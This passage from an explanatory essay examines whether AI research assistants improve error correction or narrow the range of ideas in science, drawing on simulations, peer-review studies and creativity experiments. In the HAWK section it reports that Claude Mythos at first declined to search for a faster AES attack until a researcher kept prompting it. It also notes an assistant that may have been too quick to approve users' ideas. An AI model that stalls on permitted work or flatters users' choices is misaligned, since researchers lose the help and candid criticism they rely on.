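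They also doubt the remedy, because it seems odd to hide data from people when good data are scarce. A community could instead have some stubborn members who keep testing the unpopular method, or require more evidence before it drops a method. These measures keep both methods in use and let everyone see all the results. Rosenstock and her colleagues still accept Zollman's broader conclusion that a community needs a period in which its members believe different things, and say it holds in all the models they discuss.

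This leaves a fairly narrow argument, but it applies to some research. A small field that studies weak effects in a few dozen patients at a time is much closer to Zollman's settings than a large field with clear results.

### One assistant advising everyone

In Bala and Goyal's model of an infinitely long line of researchers, each of whom sees only her immediate neighbours, the community is certain to find the better method. It is no longer certain once they add a "royal family" whose results everyone sees, because the family's bad luck can mislead everyone at once. Zollman found that the number of connections, rather than having one member at the centre, made the community less likely to find the better method. An AI assistant differs from the royal family because it mostly passes on what other people have found instead of running experiments. If it helps everyone find every result sooner,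 it adds connections to the community, as a good search engine would.

The model even gives some support to the opposite conclusion. A researcher who asks an assistant instead of her colleagues may hear less about their unpublished results, and in Zollman's hard cases that would make the community more reliable. The model also leaves out the kind of help that the office-mate gave, since its researchers never make mistakes in reasoning or criticize one another. It supports keeping different approaches alive for a while, but provides little evidence about the value of conversation.

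Researchers also ask assistants for opinions. Zollman's model leaves this out, but his example is easy to extend. Suppose all four researchers first ask the same assistant, which tells them that the new treatment looks unpromising, and they give this the weight of one bad result. C's belief falls below 0.5 before she has tried anything, so only D tests the new treatment. One bad result is now enough to end the research, which raises the chance of that happening from 16% to 40%. If the assistant is encouraging instead, B joins C and D, and the group gives up only if all three get bad results, a chance of 6.4%.

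An assistant that is right 60% of the time is as informative as one of the experiments. The chance of abandoning the better treatment in the first round is then 0.6 × 6.4% + 0.4 × 40%, or about 20%. That is slightly higher than the 16% without the assistant, even though each researcher has more information. The advice pushes all four researchers in the same direction, whereas four separate colleagues would probably have disagreed. If the researchers gave the advice the same weight but the assistant was right more than about 71% of the time, the risk would fall below 16%.

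Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated shared advice on a larger scale. Each of their 100 researchers makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do a study, and in the main simulations the value of each decision depends on nine others. In each round a researcher may copy her most successful neighbour, try changing one decision herself, or ask an assistant. The assistant advises on ten of the decisions, such as those about data analysis. It tells everyone to copy those ten choices from whoever is currently doing best, and a researcher does so only if it improves her own study.

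The assistant made the researchers' approaches more alike in every setting, reducing diversity by 25% on average. Whether this did harm depended on how cleanly the problem separated into decisions the assistant could advise on and decisions it couldn't. The shared advice helped when at least 80% of what determined a decision's value lay within its own group, particularly if researchers used the advice in moderation. At 70% or less, it brought little benefit, and heavy use did harm. The best analysis for one hospital may be wrong for the student's, because hers changed its memory test halfway through and the assistant's advice doesn't account for that.

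The assistant nearly always produced early gains, but communities whose members could handle most decisions themselves often ended up worse off than without it, because they settled on a good approach before anyone found a better one. A field that judged the assistant by its first few years might therefore be pleased with it. Choosing at random among the top tenth of researchers' approaches helped only when the problem was separable. Advice tailored to each researcher's other decisions helped much more widely and, at low rates of use, preserved diversity. However, the assistant giving this advice knew every detail of the researcher's study and exactly how well each change would work.

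Assistants in 2026 fall somewhere between these designs. They can respond to what a researcher tells them about her data, but the student didn't know about the change of memory test, so she couldn't have told her assistant about it.

The simulation probably understates the harm from bad advice. The simulated researchers can tell immediately whether a suggestion improves their work, so a useless one wastes only one round. As Fazelpour and his colleagues acknowledge, real researchers often ask for help in areas where they can't judge the answer, and the damage may not show until much later.

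## The case that error correction improves

The student with the hospital records was lucky in her colleagues. One had used the same data, another doubted her result from the start, and a third went through her code for reasons of his own. People who expect AI assistants to improve error correction can argue that few researchers have this much help. Colleagues are often busy or reluctant to criticize someone senior, and some researchers are the only people in their department who know their subject. An assistant that falls short of an ideal colleague is still useful if it's better than the help a researcher would otherwise get, and for many questions they would get none.

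### How many errors reviewers find

Peer review is easier to test than a chat at lunch, because an experimenter can plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers report. Schroter, Black and colleagues did this with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They added nine major and five minor errors of method to each of three papers, and sent all three to every reviewer during the study. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

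On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Schroter and her colleagues then gave one group face-to-face training, another a self-teaching package, and a third no training. The training made little difference. Reviewers found an average of 2.71 major errors in the second paper and 3.0 in the third. The error they noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but more than 60% of those who did not recommend rejection missed it.

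These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the rest. Journals also use more than one reviewer. If each reviewer finds 2.58 of nine errors, or 29%, three reviewers working independently would find 1 − 0.71³ = 64% between them, assuming all the errors are equally hard to spot. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors.

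Ordinary readers may do even worse. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

Some errors also can't be detected from the paper alone. Reviewers rarely have the data or the code, and wouldn't have time to check them anyway, according to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published statistics. A reviewer of the student's paper could have asked who takes the pills, but could not have discovered that her code counted some patients twice. An assistant with access to her files could at least look for that error.

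In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose doing this for every computational paper at submission. One AI agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps) would extract the paper's results, and another would rerun the code to see whether it produced them. Others would look for coding errors and odd data, and test whether the results held under reasonable changes to the analysis. Brodeur and Barbarioli argue that people could never do this for the 3 million papers published each year, since a large project in psychology took several years to replicate fewer than 30 studies. They propose a $10 million pilot covering 15,000 papers but have no results yet. Rerunning the student's code would also test only what is in her files, which don't record that the hospital changed its memory test.

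### Two committees for the same paper

An author who receives one set of reviews doesn't learn what other reviewers would have said. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently judged each of 882 papers, about a tenth of those submitted in 2021. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 papers (23%). If both had accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

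Much of this disagreement was a matter of taste. Beygelzimer and her colleagues showed the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received replies about 99 papers. The reviewer called the paper borderline in 48% of the replies, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%.

But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for that reason, and all four might have appeared if only the more favourable committee had read them. That count is small, but it excludes any flaws that both committees missed. The experiment is clear evidence that a paper's acceptance depends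 on who reads it, but weaker evidence of how many errors get through.

Reviewers at NeurIPS did not know who wrote the papers. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* suggests that when reviewers do know, they may be more likely to accept work by high-status scientists. It also cites evidence that reviewers favour results that fit their own theories. An assistant has no career to protect and will criticize a famous professor's draft if asked, though it may have picked up similar preferences from its training data.

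### The questions people keep to themselves

Asking a colleague a question interrupts him, uses up some goodwill and may reveal that the person asking doesn't understand something she is supposed to know. This can discourage the people who most need help. A new student may not want her supervisor to find out that she can't interpret a standard statistical test, and a professor who has taught the test for years may find it even harder to ask. In a lab meeting, everyone hears the question. Asking an AI assistant in private avoids these problems, and the assistant is available late at night.

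A mediocre checker can catch more errors than a good one if people consult it much more often. Suppose the student has 30 small doubts during her project, each with a 3% chance of being a real mistake. None seems worth interrupting anyone for, but on average 0.9 of them will be real mistakes. If she takes three to a colleague who never misses anything, he will catch 0.09 mistakes on average. If she takes all 30 to an assistant that catches only half of the mistakes it is shown, it will catch 0.45, or five times as many. The advantage shrinks if she can tell which doubts are serious, or if the assistant raises so many false alarms that she stops listening.

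An assistant can also check a whole program with little more effort than it takes to check a single line, while few people would ask a colleague to read all their code just in case. If the student regularly asks for such checks, the assistant can catch some mistakes she never suspected, such as the double-counted patients.

Consulting an assistant also doesn't replace a conversation for researchers who have no suitable colleague. For a researcher at a small university whose nearest fellow specialist is in another country, an assistant adds a check, even if she consults nobody else. The size of these benefits is hard to estimate because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask.

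### A day at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) directly compared working with an AI assistant to working with a colleague. Between May and July 2024, staff at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing new ideas for their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The paper's published version covers 791 people, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know which group a proposal came from rated its quality from 1 to 10.

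Each effect size in the table is a group's average score minus the average for people working alone without AI, divided by the spread of scores among those people.

| Who developed the proposal | Proposals | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 (baseline) |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 higher |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 higher |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 higher |

One person with the assistant therefore did at least as well as two people without it. The assistant also seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from another department would have brought. Among people working alone without AI, technical staff mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. People working alone with the assistant also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration than people working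 alone without it. In the 2025 version of the study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported that people working alone with the assistant also spent 16% less time on the task.

Having both a colleague and the assistant helped most in producing outstanding ideas. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% from individuals without it. Individuals with AI showed no clear improvement on this measure, although the gap between them and the pairs with AI could be due to chance.

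The experiment did not measure how well each group caught errors. Nobody planted a false figure in the background material to see who would notice, or counted how many unworkable ideas each group dropped. The experts did rate feasibility, but a proposal can look feasible and still be based on a mistake.

Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop, which was the study's closest test of criticism. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for a random choice. The researchers suggest that the assistant may have been too quick to approve of people's ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when AI had helped to develop them. They also note that some participants may not have consulted the assistant about the choice. Participants with AI still ended up with better ideas on average, because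 all five of their ideas tended to be better. That helps a company looking for new products, but error correction depends more on telling good ideas from bad ones.

Most of the pairs were strangers who worked together by video for one day. A colleague who had known the person's work for years might have helped more, and so might a model newer than GPT-4.

### A first-year student and GPT-5.5 Pro

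More recently, Fish (2026), in *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, tested whether GPT-5.5 Pro could match the progress Fish had made on a mathematical problem as a first-year PhD student.

In the problem, a planner chooses which of *g* public goods to offer, and each person uses the one they like best. The choice is stable if at least *t* people use each good on offer and fewer than *u* people would prefer any one missing good to everything on offer. Stability is easier to achieve when *u* is large. The question is how large the ratio (*u* − 1)/(*t* − 1) must be to guarantee that a stable choice exists, whatever people's preferences. A lower bound is a value the ratio must reach, and an upper bound is a value that is certainly enough.

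By 2020, two senior researchers had proved a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of *g* − 1. They conjectured that 2 would always be enough. Fish then joined them, and together they reduced the upper bound to *g* − 2. They also disproved the conjecture by showing that with seven or more goods the ratio must be at least about 2.09.

In May 2026, Fish gave the unpublished 2020 manuscript to GPT-5.5 Pro. The model reached the upper bound of *g* − 2 in all three attempts, taking about half an hour each time. In three attempts at the lower bound, it got no further than 2. Fish thought the false conjecture might have misled the model, since no better lower bound could exist if the conjecture were true. Fish then ran three more attempts with a note that the conjecture was probably false. Two made no progress and the third produced a flawed proof. Fish concluded that the model was slightly less effective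 than the student.

The lower bound matters more for error correction than the upper bound, because improving it meant showing that two experienced colleagues were wrong. GPT-5.5 Pro did not manage this even with a strong hint. But Fish calls the student's advantage fragile. Given the finished paper, which disproves the conjecture, the model found a better lower bound in all ten attempts, although only for nine or more goods. In four of ten attempts at the upper bound, it found that one result did not need a restriction the three human authors had imposed. The argument was fairly simple, but they had overlooked it, and a careful colleague reading a draft might have pointed it out.

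The comparison covers one student and one problem, and the conditions were unequal. Fish could discuss the problem with both senior researchers, while GPT-5.5 Pro received a single message each time.

### The flaw in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is genuine, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK's designers include researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam. HAWK had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, after two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview and one Anthropic researcher then found and verified a much better attack on it in about 60 hours. The computing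 cost was about $100,000.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal.

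Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it on July 28. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The Anthropic researcher was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave organizational advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem at once. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. So copies of the same model can sometimes disagree usefully.

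*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on cryptography, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The post also says that too few people study such problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. Many fields have more work to check than people to check it, so the thorough use of known tools supports the case for assistants better than a brilliant new idea would have.

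In the HAWK case, the model's work added to two years of human review. But this is a single success that Anthropic chose to publish about its own product, so it doesn't show how often such a search would find a flaw that experts had missed. The result was also unusually easy to confirm, because the attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK and anyone can see whether it recovers the key.

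A second result in the same announcement was much harder to check. Mythos found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, though the attack is far too slow to run. At first Mythos would not look for a faster attack because it treated an improvement as impossible, and a researcher had to keep prompting it. It then took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. If assistants report possible errors faster than people can check them, colleagues may have more work than before. The student could confirm a double-counted patient by comparing two hospital records, but she might need months to find out whether people who take their pills are healthier in other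 ways.

### Where the two cases part

Someone can accept that reviewers miss most planted errors and that Mythos found a real flaw in HAWK, and still fear for error correction, partly because of how assistants may affect the range of ideas researchers pursue. If people who use assistants arrive at more similar ideas, and published research narrows as a result, a field could make fewer mistakes in each paper but take longer to discover that it has been asking the wrong question.

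Whether error correction improves also depends on how assistants respond when a user is wrong. A student who takes 30 doubts to an assistant gains little if it says that all 30 are unfounded. An assistant that is willing to object may still miss errors that a colleague would have found. Trials of AI-assisted error detection and of AI feedback to reviewers test this more directly than the Procter & Gamble experiment, which can't settle it.

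Finally, the two sides disagree about whether several checks would miss the same errors. Three independent reviewers who each find 29% of the errors in a paper could find up to 64% between them. If all three relied on the same assistant, and it also found 29%, their combined total would still be 29%.

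## Whether assisted people arrive at more similar ideas

Experimenters usually test this by giving many people the same task, letting some of them use an assistant, and comparing the two groups' answers. The assisted answers tend to be better on average and more alike. The increase in similarity varies a great deal, and it may disappear if people think of the idea themselves and use the assistant only to develop it.

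### Measuring the spread of ideas

The simplest way to measure similarity is to sort the ideas into themes and count the share that nobody else had. For large sets, researchers mostly use text embeddings. An embedding model turns each idea into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two ideas is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) defines the diversity of a set as the semantic distance between its ideas, so a set is diverse if the average similarity between pairs is low. Some researchers instead average all the vectors to find the centre of the set, then measure how close each idea is to it.

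Suppose three researchers in the student's department each propose a cause of memory loss, and a panel rates the proposals out of ten.

| | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | High blood pressure (6) | High blood pressure at night (7) |
| Researcher 2 | Hearing loss (4) | Swings in blood pressure (7) |
| Researcher 3 | Poor sleep (5) | High blood pressure in middle age (7) |
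| Average quality | 5 | 7 |
| Similarity of each pair (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Average similarity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Diversity (1 minus average similarity) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each of the three researchers has a better proposal with the assistant, so none has a reason to stop using it. But if hearing loss is the real cause, the department has lost the only proposal that mentions it.

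Researchers can also use embeddings to count distinct ideas, by choosing a similarity cut-off above which two ideas are duplicates. With a cut-off of 0.85, the assisted group has two distinct ideas, because only one pair is more similar than that. At 0.75, the other two proposals both duplicate the first, so the group has one. Counts also depend on the size of the set, since a thousand people will repeat each other more than ten will.

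Embeddings reflect wording as well as content. If an assistant rewrites three different ideas in the same style, the ideas may score as more similar even though their content hasn't changed.

### Toys, stories and advertisements

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed five experiments by Lee and Chung, who had asked people to think of gifts, design toys from everyday objects or find new uses for household items. Some people used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and others searched the web or had no help. Each person submitted one idea. Lee and Chung found that ChatGPT made the average idea more creative. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) got the same results from the original data, with effect sizes from 0.32 to 1.88.

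Meincke and his colleagues looked at the whole set of ideas instead. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people using ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas had overlapping concepts, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people without ChatGPT was unique. Across the five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons.

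The toy experiment is the most extreme case. Another of the five experiments showed no clear drop in variety, and the researchers suspect that its task allowed little variety to begin with, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*. They also noticed that participants typed similar prompts. People who paste the experimenter's question into ChatGPT all get answers from the same distribution. Scientists' questions probably differ more, because scientists have different data and failed attempts.

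*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with eight-sentence stories. Some people wrote alone, and others could see up to five short story openings from GPT-4. Judges found the assisted stories more novel, especially those by people who had scored poorly on an earlier creativity test. The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser later plotted their results beside those of three other studies in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The increase in similarity was only slight for their stories but much larger in a study of proposals for reusing waste, where the most unusual suggestions came mostly from people without AI.

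In all these experiments the unassisted people worked alone. That is a fair comparison for a researcher who has nobody to ask, but one who consults an AI instead of her office-mate gives up a conversation. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran one of the few experiments that compare an AI partner with a human one. In October 2024 they recruited 2,234 people online to write advertisements for a think tank. They paired 976 with each other and 1,258 with an AI agent based on GPT-4o, which could chat, edit the text and choose pictures.

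Ju and Aral found that human-AI teams produced more uniform advertising text than human pairs did. The text's average distance from the centre of its group was about 0.30 for human pairs and 0.094 lower for human-AI teams. People with an AI partner also produced 50% more advertisements each. Judges liked the text of these advertisements better and the pictures less, and the two groups' advertisements did about equally well when Ju and Aral ran a sample on the social network X.

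Ju and Aral attribute this to delegation. People delegated 58% of the writing to an AI partner, compared with 50% to a human one, and those who delegated more to the AI produced more typical advertisements. But the extra delegation explains only a small part of the difference. Delegating everything instead of nothing was associated with a fall in distance of 0.083, so delegating eight percentage points more would lower it by less than 0.01. A likelier reason is that partners wrote about half the text in both cases, but every AI partner was the same model, while the human partners were hundreds of different people.

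The human partners were strangers who worked together for 40 minutes. Ju and Aral suggest that friendly conversation helps people share unusual ideas, though they found no clear relationship between such conversation and diversity. Nobody in their experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether the AI partner made people's ideas more alike or the human partner made them more varied.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

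*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, found that people working with AI were somewhat more creative than people without it (g = 0.27) but that their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a smaller increase in similarity (d = 0.334). This figure is positive because it measures similarity rather than diversity.

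If similarity scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an effect of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen assisted idea is more typical than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 73% of the time. With an effect of 0.334, the figure is about 59%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

Holzner and his colleagues reviewed 28 studies, but their result for diversity comes from only six observations in four of them, with 1,017 participants. Plausible values ranged from −0.40 to −1.33, and the estimate shrank to −0.66 when they removed one outlier. One of the four studies, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, seems to compare people's stories with stories that models wrote on their own. If so, it provides little evidence about people who use an assistant and still make their own choices.

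De Rooij and Biskjaer analyzed 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, using a method that accounts for the fact that results from the same study tend to be similar. They also searched specifically for work on homogenization, whereas Holzner and his colleagues searched for work on creativity and included any measures of diversity they found. De Rooij and Biskjaer's finding held up in several checks, including one for missing unpublished results. Their smaller estimate is therefore the better guide to the average, though an average across such different tasks may not apply to any one of them.

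They found a stronger effect in tasks that restrict what counts as an answer than in open-ended ones, such as listing as many unusual uses for an object as possible. Much research is restricted in this way. The student has one set of hospital records and a question about memory, and an assistant's most obvious suggestions may be the same ones it would give anyone else with hospital records. But the task in the experiment where Meincke and his colleagues saw no clear drop may have been too restricted to show one, because a question with only two or three sensible answers will get similar answers with or without an assistant.

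### After people stop using the assistant

The similarity can persist after people stop using an assistant, which suggests that it doesn't come only from copying. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports a set of randomized experiments in which some participants saw a language model's ideas, some saw its strategies for finding ideas, and some had no help. From round to round, ideas became less varied among people who had seen the model's ideas or strategies, but stayed as varied or became slightly more so among those who worked alone throughout. The groups still differed when everyone later worked without the model.

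While the help was available, the strategies narrowed each person's ideas more than the ready-made ideas did. People can see that the ideas on a list are someone else's and try to avoid them, but a strategy is harder to notice once it has become their way of approaching the problem. Researchers also ask assistants for this kind of advice, such as how to choose between possible analyses.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay similar after they stop using AI, but they call this only a possibility. If the similarity does last, asking a colleague as well as an assistant may not fully restore the variety. A researcher who talks to a colleague after using an assistant may describe her problem in the assistant's terms, and the colleague will start from that description.

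### When people bring their own ideas

Dong and Yakura (2026) studied having an idea separately from developing it in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. In March 2026 they asked 644 people to write short metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a very boring class. One group had no AI, another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and a third wrote a metaphor first and then saw five suggested explanations of it. About half the writers were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other first languages between them.

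The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the centre of the others, so a higher number means less diversity.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more uniform when GPT-4o supplied them, but were about as diverse as without AI when it only helped to explain metaphors the writers already had. The non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers' in the first and third rows, but in the second row the difference was too small to detect. Dong and Yakura treat this as a sign that AI ideas can cancel the advantage of a mixed group. Their data are consistent with that, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

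The result for explanations changes when the measurement includes the explanations as well as the metaphors. The third group then looks more uniform than the people without AI, and no more diverse than the group that saw ready-made metaphors. So GPT-4o seems to have made people's prose more alike without affecting their ideas. This is a reason for caution about experiments that measure whole stories or advertisements, because some of the similarity they find may be in style.

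A randomized experiment with cartoon captions had a similar result. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, AI reduced diversity when it helped people think of captions, but not when people wrote the captions and AI helped choose among them.

These results are fairly encouraging for science, because the academic scientists in OpenAI's study mostly brought ChatGPT an idea or a question of their own. But refining a research idea is not much like explaining a metaphor, since Dong and Yakura's writers kept their metaphor whatever GPT-4o suggested. A scientist who asks for help with a vague plan expects the plan to change, and may end up with a different question from the one she brought. The scientists in OpenAI's study who asked ChatGPT to propose the question were closer to the condition in which diversity fell.

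People also have some reason to choose the kind of help that makes their ideas more similar. Seeing GPT-4o's metaphors raised native speakers' scores for both originality and fit, as rated by independent judges who didn't know who had used AI. The gains in originality were largest for the weakest metaphors. Non-native speakers improved on fit but not, on average, on originality.

Dong and Yakura then replaced the participants with models. They wrote a description of each participant's background and had three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b, answer as that person would. Every simulated set was less diverse than every human one, including the set from people who had seen GPT-4o's metaphors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with about 75% of the diversity of people without AI. Making the models' choices more random increased diversity only up to a limit. GPT-4o mini exceeded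 that limit at the highest setting, but about one word in seven was then gibberish. A researcher who asked one of these models to play ten colleagues would therefore get a narrower range of answers than ten real colleagues would give.

### Ideas for research

Thinking up a metaphor or a toy takes minutes and no training, so experiments with researchers are more informative, though there are fewer of them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to write one research idea each. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. Experts, some of whom had also written one, judged all the ideas without knowing where they came from. They rated the agent's ideas more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the researchers' ideas.

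The agent generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic so that it could pick the best. Si and his colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, which left only about 200. The agent had a different random selection of papers to read each time and instructions not to repeat itself. So varying what the model read was not enough to keep its ideas distinct, at least for this model and on fairly narrow topics.

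Even so, 200 distinct ideas are far more than one researcher would probably think of in an afternoon. An assistant could widen the range of ideas each researcher considers and still narrow the range a field considers, if everyone chooses from the same 200. There is also no human duplication rate to compare, because nobody asked people for 4,000 ideas on one topic. The researchers' ideas were not their best, since most thought of theirs on the spot and on average placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

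The high novelty scores fell in a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). It randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, with 24 given an idea from the agent and 19 given one from a person. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
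|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

When researchers tried the ideas, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas finished slightly behind, although with so few projects that gap could be due to chance. Experiments on creativity usually present a trade-off in which a group gives up some variety for better ideas on average, but they judge the ideas on paper. If the advantage of AI ideas disappears once someone tries them, a field could give up variety and get little in return. Researchers would also spend about 100 hours on each idea before finding out, when a colleague who had tried something similar might have warned them at the start. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is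 now more than two years old, and newer models may propose ideas that work better in practice.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that the paper built on. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those studies and proposed a new idea. The researchers sorted all the human and AI ideas by the reason for doing the research, such as a conflict between two results, an unexplained finding, or two bodies of work that had never been connected.

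Making a connection of that last kind was the reason behind 12.1% of the human ideas, but between 47.1% and 64.2% of each model's ideas. The researchers summarized the spread across their seven categories with normalized entropy,

H = −Σ p log p / log 7

where p is the share of ideas in each category. It equals 1 if the ideas are spread evenly over all seven and 0 if they all fall into one. A source with half its ideas in one category and the rest spread evenly over the other six would score 0.82. The human ideas scored 0.93 and the models between 0.55 and 0.76.

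The preference for connections matters for error correction because researchers who join two bodies of work usually assume both are sound. They are more likely to find an error when they start from a conflict between two results or a suspicion that a method fails.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They were instructed to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages connections, and each gave only its first answer. The human ideas came from thousands of authors and had passed peer review. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, also did the sorting, though its results closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers. Chen's and Si's teams both studied ideas from models working alone, whereas a researcher who reads a model's suggestion can reject it, change it or notice that it is the obvious thing to do.

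Holzner and his colleagues included one study of assisted academics, in which 310 participants worked on research proposals with GPT-4. Diversity fell more among academics (g = −1.26) than in the analysis as a whole. But that estimate seems to be based on this study and the one that compared people's stories with models' stories, and its plausible range runs from −0.19 to −2.34. The estimate gives no reason to think that experts are immune, and it is too imprecise to show that they are affected more than other people.

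### The missing comparison with colleagues

Colleagues make each other's ideas more alike too. The student and her office-mate read the same papers and hear each other's complaints, and after a few years they may well propose similar studies. But researchers in other cities have different office-mates, so if 30 researchers work in 15 pairs, conversation might leave them with 15 different outlooks. If all 30 consult the same assistant, it could draw them towards one. Differences between laboratories would then shrink more than differences within them.

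No experiment described here measured whether researchers who consult AI instead of colleagues arrive at more similar ideas. The people without AI nearly always worked alone, and Ju and Aral's human pairs wrote advertisements with strangers. *The Cybernetic Teammate* included pairs from the same company, but its closest result comes from people who worked alone. Among them, AI made the proposals of technical and commercial staff more alike, so the company got fewer proposals that only an engineer would have made.

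Most of these experiments, including some run in 2026, also gave people an assistant from 2024 or earlier. A newer assistant that remembers a researcher's past work might give her more individual advice, but it might also persuade more people to accept its first suggestion.

The laboratory evidence is strong enough to expect the range of ideas to narrow somewhat when many researchers ask an assistant about the same problem. The evidence is much weaker on how large the effect is among experts, who bring more knowledge to the conversation and have more reason to look for something their rivals have missed. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study of experts' proposals to the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. Proposals written with AI stayed closer to research that had already won funding. The scientists chose whether to use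 AI, so the difference may arise because more cautious applicants used it more.

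## Whether published research has narrowed

Even if assistants make people's ideas more alike in experiments, a field could stay varied because its members work on different problems and compete to be first. Several teams have looked for narrowing in the published literature, but none assigned scientists to work with or without AI.

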